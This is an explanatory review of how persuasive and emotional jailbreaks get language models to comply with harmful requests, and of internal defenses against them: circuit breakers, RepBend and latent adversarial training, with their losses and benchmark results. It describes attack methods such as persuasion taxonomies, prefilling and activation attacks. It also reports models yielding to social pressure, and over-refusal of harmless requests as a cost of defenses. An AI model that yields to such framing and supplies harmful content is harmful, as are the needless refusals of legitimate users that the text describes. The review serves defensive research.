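# Circuit breakers and other representation-level defenses against persuasive and emotional jailbreaks

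## What is a persuasion-style jailbreak, and what does it mean to defend a model from the inside?

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that leads a model to answer such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks put the request into a cipher or attach a string of meaningless characters that a computer search has found to work. A persuasion-style jailbreak instead rewrites the harmful request in ordinary, persuasive language.

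If a user plainly asks for instructions to make a controlled drug, the model will probably refuse. The user can instead claim a professional position that seems to justify the request, or tell a story of personal crisis in which somebody suffers unless the answer comes soon. These requests differ only in their framing, which is the story or appeal around the request. The instructions would be the same each time and could do the same harm.

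A developer can try to teach the model to refuse harmful requests that use each of these appeals. Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and activation steering instead defend the model from the inside, which means that they act on the numbers it computes while it reads and answers. Developers hope that harmful content produces similar numbers whatever story surrounds it.

### The persuasion taxonomy and its first results

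*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. Most are familiar from daily life, such as logical appeal, expert endorsement, encouragement and social proof (pointing out that others already do something). The list also includes threats, deception and social sabotage, which Zeng and colleagues class as unethical.

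The emotion-based strategy has three techniques: positive emotional appeal, negative emotional appeal and storytelling. A broader definition of emotional appeals covers those that work through distress, pity, guilt, affection or urgency. It would include time pressure and loyalty appeals, which the taxonomy puts under scarcity and relationships. Researchers can draw these boundaries differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) treats persuasion as one of seven families of jailbreak, and within that family it groups emotion with reciprocity and commitment, and urgency with scarcity.

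To test the techniques, Zeng and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests using one technique at a time. They called the rewrites persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), and other researchers have since used them as a standard test. In the first experiment, they took 42 harmful requests from 14 risk categories and generated 20 rewrites of each request for each technique, for 33,600 prompts in total. The target model, GPT-3.5, refused all the original requests. GPT-4 then scored the answers to the rewrites for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Logical appeal and authority endorsement worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats worked comparatively badly.

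How well each technique worked also depended on the topic. Negative emotional appeals worked better for political campaigning than for unauthorised legal practice, and logical appeals showed the opposite pattern. Blocking a few techniques would therefore leave others that work for a given topic.

A second experiment used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. For each request, Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 techniques up to ten times, stopping at the first success. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which a model complies under a given attack, reached 92% on Llama 2 7B Chat, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4. Because each request allowed up to 400 attempts, these figures show how often a persistent user could succeed and are a poor guide to the chance that a single message works. In three passes, the attacks never succeeded on Claude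 1 or Claude 2, compared with an ASR of 88% on GPT-4. All of these models are now several generations old, but the Claude result shows that even then, not all language models were highly susceptible. Zeng and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training explained the difference, but they did not test this.

Zeng and colleagues also tried seven existing defenses that alter or inspect the prompt. The most effective one on GPT-4, which rephrases the prompt before the model answers it, still left an ASR of 60%. The defenses they designed against persuasion did better. A system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) telling GPT-4 to resist persuasion lowered the ASR to 38%. A second model, which they trained to summarise each prompt down to its core request, lowered it to 2%. GPT-4 mostly refused the requests once the summariser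 had removed the persuasive appeal, which is good evidence that the appeal had led it to comply. However, the summariser also lowered GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, from 8.97 to 6.65.

### How susceptible are current models?

Newer models are harder to persuade, but studies disagree widely on how much of the problem remains, largely because they measure different things.

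Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, held 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In each, they asked for help making one of six regulated substances. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length and tone that lacked the appeal, to separate the effect of persuasion from that of a longer or more elaborate message. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The 16-point difference is more informative than either rate alone. Neither is a general rate of failure, because the researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, and they counted partial answers as compliance.

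Appeals to shared identity had one of the largest effects, raising compliance from 23% to 45%, while praise raised it from 19% to 26%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports a much larger increase for one request, which Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a stranger and 66% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a family member. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects the tactic, so the researchers had to make their appeals less obvious.

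*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a white paper from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports much lower rates. Franco tested one-shot persuasive rewrites of 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if four of five judge models confirmed it. The attack success rate was 3.00% on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

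Part of such a gap could arise because some models return no answer to suspicious prompts, so Franco recalculated the rates for answered prompts only. They came to 3.07%, 0.69% and 9.50%, which did not change the models' ranking. Under an attack that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's answers, the same correction brought the three models close together, at between 9.7% and 12.1%. Resistance to persuasion thus seems to vary more between models than resistance to this kind of search does, and a new release can lose it. However, Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the others, and his version of PAP includes role-play and hypothetical scenarios as well as emotional and social appeals.

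*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities, rewrote them in 71 ways and tried them on nine commercial models. Emotional manipulation had the highest success rate, at 4.9%, compared with 2.7% for Base64, a common text encoding. The preprint's success rates do not all agree with one another, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. *The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly* (2025) tested models that reason over images and text. Their harmful output increased as the emotional pressure went from low to high, even though they still identified the danger in the images.

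### Why filters for odd-looking text miss persuasion

One common filter measures perplexity, i.e. how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 25 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. Random-looking strings score in the thousands, so a filter can block any text that scores above a threshold set well above normal prose.

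In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) found that prompts with computer-optimised suffixes had a perplexity of about 15,900, while persuasive prompts scored between 24 and 27. Any threshold low enough to catch the persuasive prompts would also catch a great deal of harmless writing, because these prompts are fluent prose. Zeng and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their tests for this reason.

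The fluent prompts were also more effective. On Llama 2, 1.54% of requests succeeded when asked plainly, 4.42% with the optimised suffixes, and 27.69% with the persuasive rewrites. On Phi-4, the persuasive rewrites raised the success rate from 0.77% to 29.42%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of persuasion, because a request counted as broken if any one of seven rewrites worked, while the plain request was tried only once.

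### Refusal training and adversarial training

Refusal training is the standard way to make a model decline harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust its weights (the numbers learned during training) until it is likely to refuse. Often they add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation uses the same comparisons but doesn't train the separate scoring model used in that method.

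All three methods rely on examples, each framed in a particular way. A model can learn to refuse a blunt request for a drug recipe and still provide the recipe when the request resembles the many harmless appeals for help in its training data. Meincke and colleagues suggest that training may add to the problem, because human raters reward polite and cooperative answers, which reinforces yielding to social pressure. They consider this the most plausible explanation but have not shown that it is the cause.

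Adversarial training adds attacks to the examples. Developers search for prompts that break the model, train it to refuse them, and repeat. In mathematical form, they look for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, across harmful requests x, of [ max over attacks a in A of loss(θ, a(x)) ],

where A is the set of attacks they try and the loss is high when the model complies. The inner maximum picks the most damaging attack for each request, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights against it. Nothing in the formula covers an attack outside A, although the resulting model may resist some of those too.

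When Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024, their main complaint about adversarial training was that it fixes the weaknesses particular attacks have exposed, but new attacks exploit others. Persuasion is a clear example of this problem because an attacker can combine the 40 persuasion techniques in one message and adapt them to any topic. Gasmi and colleagues note that new variants of a jailbreak often appear in online communities within days of a patch.

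A defense built for one kind of attack can work against another. When Zeng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 in its system prompt to resist persuasion, the success rate of optimised gibberish suffixes also fell, from 86% to 0%. A deployed model can also resist most one-shot persuasion. Fable 5's attack success rate was 0.42%, although Franco had no access to the model's internals and could not tell which safeguard was responsible.

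### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, or internal representations, and in a mid-sized model each contains several thousand numbers.

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers share a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back:

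new vector = old vector + layer's contribution.

Information that an early layer adds can therefore remain available to all later layers. An intervention at one layer, such as adding another vector, also affects everything the model computes afterwards.

Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. As the activation vector moves along that direction, the concept grows stronger or weaker. The simplest way to find such a direction is a difference of means. Researchers run two sets of prompts through the model, such as harmful and harmless requests, average each set's activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other.

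Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 2). Two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (3, 3), with a mean of (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 0), so the direction runs along the first number, and the second number doesn't help tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A new prompt with the activation (4.5, 7) falls on the harmful side because its first number is above the midpoint of 3.5. Subtracting the direction would move it to (1.5, 7), on the harmless side.

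The method finds whatever separates the two sets on average. If the harmful prompts were also longer or more formal than the harmless ones, the direction would partly track length or formality. Researchers therefore have to match the sets carefully and check that changing the activation along the direction changes what the model does.

Circuit breakers retrain the model to disrupt its own internal states when it starts to produce harmful content. Latent adversarial training trains the model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations. Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or removes one, while it answers, without changing its weights.

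Defenses that act on a model's internal representations would be easier to build if persuasive or emotional framing changed only the surface text and left the internal signs of harm as they were. Whether it does is an empirical question. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that a model's representation of harm is distinct from its tendency to refuse. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports that emotional wording shifts activations within a group of refusal-related directions even when the request is harmless. A defense that acts on those directions could therefore affect harmless requests from people who are upset.

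### How researchers measure success and cost

The ASR measures how well a defense works, but its meaning depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what the judge counts as compliance. An ASR that allows 400 attempts is not comparable to one that allows a single rewrite, even when both are labeled PAP. Over-refusal, which means refusing or failing to answer harmless requests, measures how much the defense reduces the model's usefulness. Neither measure means much alone, since a model that answered nothing would have an ASR of zero but be useless.

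Several public collections of prompts supply the test material:

- HarmBench contains harmful requests across many categories, with a standard procedure for comparing attacks and defenses.
- JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics.
- XSTest contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, for instance through a violent word in an innocent sense, along with unsafe prompts for contrast.
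- OR-Bench is a much larger, machine-generated set of prompts that seem harmful and are not.
- WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT.
- CoCoNot contains requests that a model should decline or qualify for a range of reasons, plus similar requests that it should answer.

The most important questions about defenses that act on a model's internal states are whether they work regardless of how a harmful request is framed, and how badly they affect people who make harmless requests, including those writing in real distress.

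## How do circuit breakers work?

A language model writes a harmful answer one token at a time, and its activations must represent the harmful content at every step. Refusal training makes the model unlikely to begin such an answer but has much less effect on the activations that would produce the rest, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can often obtain the whole answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt those activations directly.

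The main circuit breaker method is representation rerouting (RR), which retrains the model so that its activations on harmful text become orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones. This is meant to prevent later layers from using the changed activations to continue the answer. An attacker needs the model to keep answering until the answer is complete, so the defense has many chances to interrupt it.

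### The training procedure

RR uses two copies of the same model. Developers freeze the weights of one copy, which gives them a fixed record of the original activations. To the other copy they attach low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Where the model has a weight matrix W, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

new W = W + B × A.

Training adjusts only the adapters. A rank-16 adapter (a common choice) for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 131,000 numbers, while the matrix itself holds about 16.8 million. Zou and colleagues preferred adapters to changing the weights directly because they wanted stable training that preserved the model's ordinary behaviour.

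The procedure also needs two sets of examples. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text, on which the activations should change. The retain set contains text on which they should stay as they were. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each set.
2. Run both batches through both copies of the model and record the activations at the chosen layers.
3. On the harmful examples, measure how closely the new activations still point in the original direction. On the retained examples, measure how far they have moved.
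4. Adjust the adapters to reduce a weighted sum of these two quantities.

Zou and colleagues applied this method to two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, placed adapters in every layer from 0 to 20, and trained for 150 steps with batches of 16. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Adversarial training usually takes far more computation because developers must keep searching for new attacks while they train.

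### Why the harmful requests are missing

Zou and colleagues built the circuit-breaker set by having a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers to them, across many categories of harm. They dropped any example that closely resembled a HarmBench request, to keep test requests out of the training data. The retain set contained UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary instructional conversations, and the XSTest prompts. Because a model trained this way has seen the XSTest prompts, a good XSTest score is weak evidence that it can handle harmless requests in general.

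Llama-3 posed a further problem because it already refuses many harmful requests. When it reads such a request followed by a harmful answer, its activations may partly reflect its tendency to refuse, but RR needs to act on the activations that occur once an attack has defeated the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the harmful requests from some examples and kept only the answers, so that the model would process harmful text without a request that could trigger a refusal.

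Adding examples that have a harmful answer but no request lowered Llama-3's average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. These examples are also relevant to persuasion because they contain no framing, so the model cannot learn to associate the harmful answer with a particular appeal. Zou and colleagues removed the requests only to get past Llama-3's refusals, but they call the method independent of the attack because, they argue, the activations behind a harmful output do not depend on which attack elicits it. For persuasion, that holds only if the framing leaves those activations largely unchanged.

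For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues also added ordinary refusals to the retain set so that RR would not damage the model's existing ability to refuse. This made the model slightly less robust, raising its average ASR from 0.6% to 2.5%, but it also raised its MT-Bench score from 7.7 to 8.0. Mistral-7B needed neither change because they considered it to have no refusal mechanism worth protecting.

### The two losses

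For harmful examples, RR uses the cosine similarity between the original activation vector and the new one. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

rerouting loss = ReLU( (original · new) / (‖original‖ × ‖new‖) ).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results, and ‖ ‖ means a vector's length. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

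Suppose the original activation is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If training moves it to (4, 3), also of length 5, the cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The vector still points in nearly the same direction, so the loss remains high. If training moves it to (4, −3), the similarity is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, and the loss is also 0. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), would give a similarity of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Pushing the activation past a right angle therefore doesn't reduce the loss any further. This makes sense because an activation pointing the opposite way could still carry usable information about the original.

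For retained examples, the loss is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two vectors:

retain loss = ‖original − new‖.

Distance reflects changes in a vector's length as well as its direction, while cosine similarity reflects only direction. If (3, 4) became (6, 8), the cosine similarity between the two would still be 1, but the distance would be 5. Representation rerouting (RR) uses distance on harmless text, so it penalises any change to the representation. The vector's length is unconstrained on harmful text, where RR uses cosine similarity.

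The total loss at training step t, out of T steps, is

c_s × rerouting loss + c_r × retain loss,

where c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T.

The constant α sets the overall strength, and Zou and colleagues used 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama-3. During training, the weight on disrupting harmful activations falls from α to α/2, while the weight on preserving harmless ones rises from 0 to α/2. The two weights always add up to α. With α = 10, for example, they are 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training.

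An earlier method for removing dangerous knowledge from models, called RMU, pushes harmful activations toward a fixed random vector instead. When Zou and colleagues tried this loss on Llama-3, training failed to converge. A version that used a different random target at each step converged but left an average ASR of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, the RMU loss gave a lower ASR than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). The cosine loss isn't always the most protective choice, so the case for it is that it balances safety and usefulness well and needs little tuning.

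### What happens when the breaker trips

The model will usually still refuse a plain request for something harmful. The circuit breaker matters when an attack has defeated that refusal. Often, the model begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before it reaches any useful detail. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) attributes this to activations far outside the model's normal range, which disrupt text generation.

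To look for the effect in the activations, Zou and colleagues started the model's answer with the opening words of instructions for making a drug, then compared the two copies of the model layer by layer. The activations barely differed at layer 5, but from layer 10 onward their cosine similarity fell sharply while the model was still processing the supplied words. The activation vectors often became much longer too, although the loss didn't require this.

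The breaker sometimes trips later. When Zou and colleagues disguised the spelling of the drug's name, Mistral's activations changed only after it had begun to write its answer. Because the method relies on the content of the answer, a disguise that doesn't trip the breaker at first can still fail once the model writes something explicitly harmful.

Incoherent text makes attacks harder to score. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked the public circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 by optimising the numerical vectors that represent its input, with six attempts per request. The attack succeeded on 90% of requests according to HarmBench's judge, but the figure was 29% with StrongREJECT, a judge that grades how harmful an answer is. Simko and colleagues think that HarmBench's judge often relies on the first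 few words and counts an answer as harmful even if the rest is nonsense. The lower figure is probably closer to the real danger, but it is still much too high for a defence against anyone who can manipulate a model's inputs this directly.

Incoherent output is also a poor way to refuse a request. It gives the user no explanation, so someone whose harmless request was mistaken for a harmful one cannot tell what went wrong. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when the circuit breaker activates, then stopping the output and displaying a clear message instead.

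### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested both models on HarmBench requests under ten conditions: the plain request and nine attacks. RR lowered the average ASR from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3. These were strong results for 2024. The training included none of the attacks, although the researchers chose settings such as α partly using some fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set.

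Several of the attacks need an explanation:

- GCG adds a computer-optimised suffix of odd-looking characters to the request.
- TAP-T uses prompts that an automated search found by working against another model.
- PAIR has an attacking language model rewrite the request in natural language, look at the target's answer and try again.
- Prefilling starts the model's answer with words of agreement.
- The embedding attack optimises the input vectors directly, which requires full access to the model.
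- The activation attack pushes the model's activations along a direction that makes it less likely to refuse.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Zou and colleagues reported.

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral with RR | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
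| TAP-T | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Activation attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Critics complain that adversarial training fixes only particular weaknesses, and the adversarially trained Mistral is an example. Its developers trained it against GCG, which it resisted better than the RR model did, but it remained highly vulnerable to TAP-T and PAIR, which use fluent language. It also lost more usefulness, scoring 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.60 for the original model and 7.53 for the RR version.

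The activation attack suppresses refusal by changing the model's internal activations, so it is a good test of whether RR does more than strengthen refusal. The attack succeeded on 91.2% of requests against the original Llama-3 and on 8.7% against the model with RR. Much of RR's protection therefore seems to remain even when the attack suppresses refusal.

PAIR is the attack in the table most like a persuasion-style jailbreak. It was the strongest text-based attack on both RR models, with success rates of 23.3% on Mistral and 7.5% on Llama-3, though it was not the strongest on either model before RR. RR cut PAIR's success rate by about two-thirds on Mistral and 60% on Llama-3, while it cut the average across attacks by 87% and 90%. This suggests that RR works less well against fluent rewrites that respond to the model's answers. Persuasion itself may not be the reason, because PAIR can use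 any kind of rewriting and gets feedback on each attempt. Zou and colleagues cited the work that introduced PAP but did not test PAP. They also limited their claims to single-turn conversations, whereas a user who relies on guilt or friendship might build up the appeal over many messages.

The same paper introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Its average ASR was 0.8%. The embedding attack succeeded 7.9% of the time, and every other attack failed completely. Cygnet's MT-Bench score was 8.21, slightly above the original model's 8.05. These results show that a small model could be both robust to these attacks and useful, but they are weak evidence about RR alone because Cygnet combines several methods.

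RR also worked on image inputs and tool use. Zou and colleagues used it to train a model that takes both images and text, then altered images pixel by pixel to make the model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% of the time with RR. To test models that use software tools, they wrote 100 requests for harmful actions and forced the model to begin its response by calling a tool. With RR, compliance fell from 82% to 14%, and performance on a standard test of tool use did not decline.

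The effect on harmless requests is less clear from these tests. Scores on MT-Bench and the knowledge benchmarks barely changed, but Llama-3's refusal rate on harmless WildChat conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports a much larger rise on OR-Bench.

### How far the protection carries over

With RR, developers don't have to list every attack, but they still have to list the harms. Zou and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting the circuit-breaker set into six categories of harm and training a separate model on each. Every model was well protected against the category it was trained on, but its protection against the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, generalized better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

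The effect was weaker on Mistral, where protection held up fairly well across categories. Even so, developers cannot count on RR to cover a kind of harm they left out of the training data. The same emotional appeal may fail for a harm the data covers but succeed for an unfamiliar one, and the difference would then come from the harmful content requested rather than the appeal.

Simko and colleagues tested how well the change carries over when the same content takes a different form. They took 159 HarmBench requests with harmful responses, then translated them into five languages and randomised their capital letters. For each altered version, they divided how far a defense moved the model's activations on that text by how far it moved them on the original. A ratio of 1 means the defense moved both equally, and a ratio near 0 means it barely moved the activations on the altered text. They took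 the worst ratio for each request and averaged these across requests.

For circuit breakers, the average was 0.63 when measured by distance and 0.49 when measured by cosine. In the worst cases, changing only the surface form of harmful content reduced the defense's effect on the activations by roughly a third to a half. The test did not include persuasive framing, which alters a text in a different way, and a smaller shift in activations does not necessarily mean that the attack succeeds.

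### RepBend and the triplet loss

The best-known successor to RR is RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, built from the simple vector differences used in activation steering. Like RR, it compares a frozen model M with a copy M′ that has adapters. Its loss has four terms:

loss = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β cos(A_u) + γ KL(M, M′).

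Here v_s is the difference between the two models' activations on safe text, and v_u is their difference on unsafe text. Each term has its own purpose:

- ½‖v_s‖ keeps the activations on safe text close to the original, much like RR's retain loss. Safe text includes harmful requests followed by refusals.
- −α‖v_u‖ falls as the activations on unsafe text move away from the original, so training pushes them apart.
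- −β cos(A_u) falls as the new activations for different harmful prompts become more alike. This encourages a consistent refusal where RR might produce scattered nonsense.
- γ KL(M, M′) measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ on safe text, and so protects the model's ordinary answers.

Yousefpour and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.1 and γ to 0.3. They preserved safe activations at every layer but pushed unsafe ones apart only from layer 20 onward, where their experiments showed the largest benefit.

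The most important difference from RR is that RepBend has no point at which it stops pushing the vectors apart. In the earlier example, RR stopped pushing once (3, 4) had become (4, −3), because the two are at right angles. They are about 7.1 apart, and under RepBend, stretching the new vector to (8, −6) would increase the distance to about 11.2 and lower the loss further. Simko and colleagues point out that this loss term can fall without limit, so developers have to stop training at the right moment and balance the other terms carefully. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that RepBend can be sensitive to these settings.

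In the RepBend paper's tests, RepBend lowered the average attack success rate over eight attacks from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama-3. Circuit breakers trained by the same researchers lowered it to 19.2% and 8.6%. Most of the difference on Llama-3 came from attacks that require access to the model's internals, where RepBend averaged 3.3% and circuit breakers 18.0%. On the five text-only tests, which include PAP, the two were practically equal, with RepBend at 3.0% and circuit breakers at 2.9%. RepBend's advantage therefore matters much less against a user who can only type messages to Llama-3, although on Mistral it was clearly better on text-only tests too.

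RepBend tries to make models refuse harmful requests instead of producing garbled text. This seems to have worked fairly well on Llama-3, which produced garbled text for only 3 of 320 harmful requests. Garbled text was more frequent on Mistral. Yousefpour and colleagues suspect that a model with weaker safety training has to be changed more, which leaves it less able to write a proper refusal.

Studies disagree about how much RepBend reduces a model's usefulness. Yousefpour and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only from 74.5% to 73.0%. Simko and colleagues tested the public RepBend model and found a drop from 75% to 49%, along with a drop from 46% to 2% on a test of truthful written answers. The public circuit-breaker model, which uses RR, stayed at 75% on GSM8K. The two teams may have presented the problems differently. If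 so, the damage from RepBend depends on the format of the question, and a single benchmark run could easily miss it. Until someone explains the gap, the evidence that ordinary abilities stay intact is stronger for RR than for RepBend.

Simko and colleagues proposed a loss that includes both RR and RepBend as simplified special cases. For harmful text it takes the form

ReLU( distance to the centre of the new harmful activations − distance to the original activation + margin ).

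Like RepBend, this loss gathers harmful activations into a cluster, but it falls to zero and stops pushing once the new activation is closer to the centre than to its original position by at least the margin. A matching term for harmless text keeps those activations near their original positions and away from the harmful cluster, which neither RR nor RepBend does explicitly. On Llama-3, this triplet loss reduced the success rate of a stronger variant of GCG to 0%, compared with 13.75% for circuit breakers and 11.25% for RepBend, according to HarmBench's judge. GSM8K accuracy fell by only about one point. But the tests used optimised strings and vectors, so they do not show whether the triplet loss is also better against persuasive language.

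### Newer, larger and reasoning models

Researchers have since applied RR to newer open models, with mixed results. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) trained circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet loss on six model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-2, so these methods can be applied beyond the two models Zou and colleagues used. But the original settings do not always work on other models. *HARC* (2026) reports that circuit breakers only partly reduced attack success on Qwen-2.5-7B, and worked less well there than on Llama-3.1-8B, even after a search over different pairs of layers. In the sparse-autoencoder study, RR needed 500 training steps instead of 150 to disrupt harmful activations well enough while preserving harmless ones.

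These differences matter when a paper uses circuit breakers as a baseline. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applied the rerouting loss only at layer 20 and trained on its own data. A poor result from such a version might be due to the new settings as much as the method. The name is also used for defenses that work differently. *TraceRouter* (2026) describes its method as a causal circuit breaker, but the method cuts the pathways through which harmful information reaches the output rather than training activations to become orthogonal.

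Yousefpour and colleagues tested RepBend on models up to the size of Qwen2.5-14B, where it cut the attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests from 17.2% to 7.5%. They caution that nobody had yet tested it on much larger models, including the leading commercial ones. Simko and colleagues doubt that their own method would scale easily to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, because its most demanding version needed up to 12 hours on one H200 processor for an 8-billion-parameter model.

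Reasoning models pose a different problem because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that this reasoning can suppress a model's existing safety behaviour. It proposes using a separate safety classifier to train the model's activations to represent the risk before the reasoning begins. RR could in principle interrupt harmful reasoning at any point, but a chain of thought may also discuss harmful content for good reasons, such as deciding whether to refuse, and interrupting it then would ruin a legitimate answer.

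*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) is closer to RR and names circuit breakers as the most closely related method. Its method temporarily prunes a reasoning model's most active abilities to uncover safety features that later training has hidden, then trains the model's activations to move toward those features. RR instead needs a prepared set of harmful answers and pushes activations away from them. Neither of these two methods is a version of RR, and no version seems to have been published for reasoning models or for models as large as those the leading companies deploy.

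## How does latent adversarial training work?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) aims to make a model refuse reliably so that it never begins a harmful answer, whereas representation rerouting disrupts the answer while the model is writing it. During training, an optimisation procedure called the adversary disturbs the model's activations to make it comply with a harmful request. Developers then adjust the weights until the model refuses despite the disturbance.

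Ordinary adversarial training uses text attacks, which are slow to find because text is made of separate tokens and the search has to try one substitution after another. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations instead. These are continuous numbers, so an optimiser can adjust all of them at once by small amounts. One such change may also have the same effect on the model as many different prompts. If so, developers could defend against persuasion without collecting examples of each appeal.

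### The two objectives

Let δ be the vector that the adversary adds to the activations, and ε the greatest length it may have. LAT looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, across harmful requests x, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x, δ) ].

This is the adversarial training formula, except that the adversary chooses from all vectors of length ε or less instead of from a set of attacks on the text. As before, the loss is high when the model complies.

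In untargeted LAT, the adversary makes the refusal as unlikely as possible:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log P(refusal | x, δ).

Here P(refusal | x, δ) is the probability that the model refuses request x when δ disturbs its activations. The adversary can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, which is of no use to a real attacker. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead used targeted LAT, in which the adversary aims for a specific harmful answer:

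min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log P(harmful answer | x, δ).

In their jailbreak experiments, the adversary pursued both aims at once. The model's loss was the mirror image, with δ still in place:

−log P(refusal | x, δ) − log(1 − P(harmful answer | x, δ)).

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. A third term protects ordinary behaviour. For Llama-3, it was a KL term like the one in RepBend, applied to harmless conversations, which the adversary does not perturb.

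### What the norm bound assumes

The limit ε is the norm bound. To see why it matters, suppose the activation is a single number, which is 1 for a certain harmful request. The model multiplies it by a weight of 2 to get a refusal score, and refuses if the score is at least 1. The request scores 2 when the activation is undisturbed, so the model refuses.

If the adversary can move the activation by up to 0.6, the worst case is an activation of 0.4, which scores 0.8, and the model complies. Training raises the weight to 3, so the worst case scores 1.2 and the model refuses for any shift of up to 0.6. But a prompt that moves the activation by 0.9 lowers it to 0.1, which scores only 0.3, so the model still complies.

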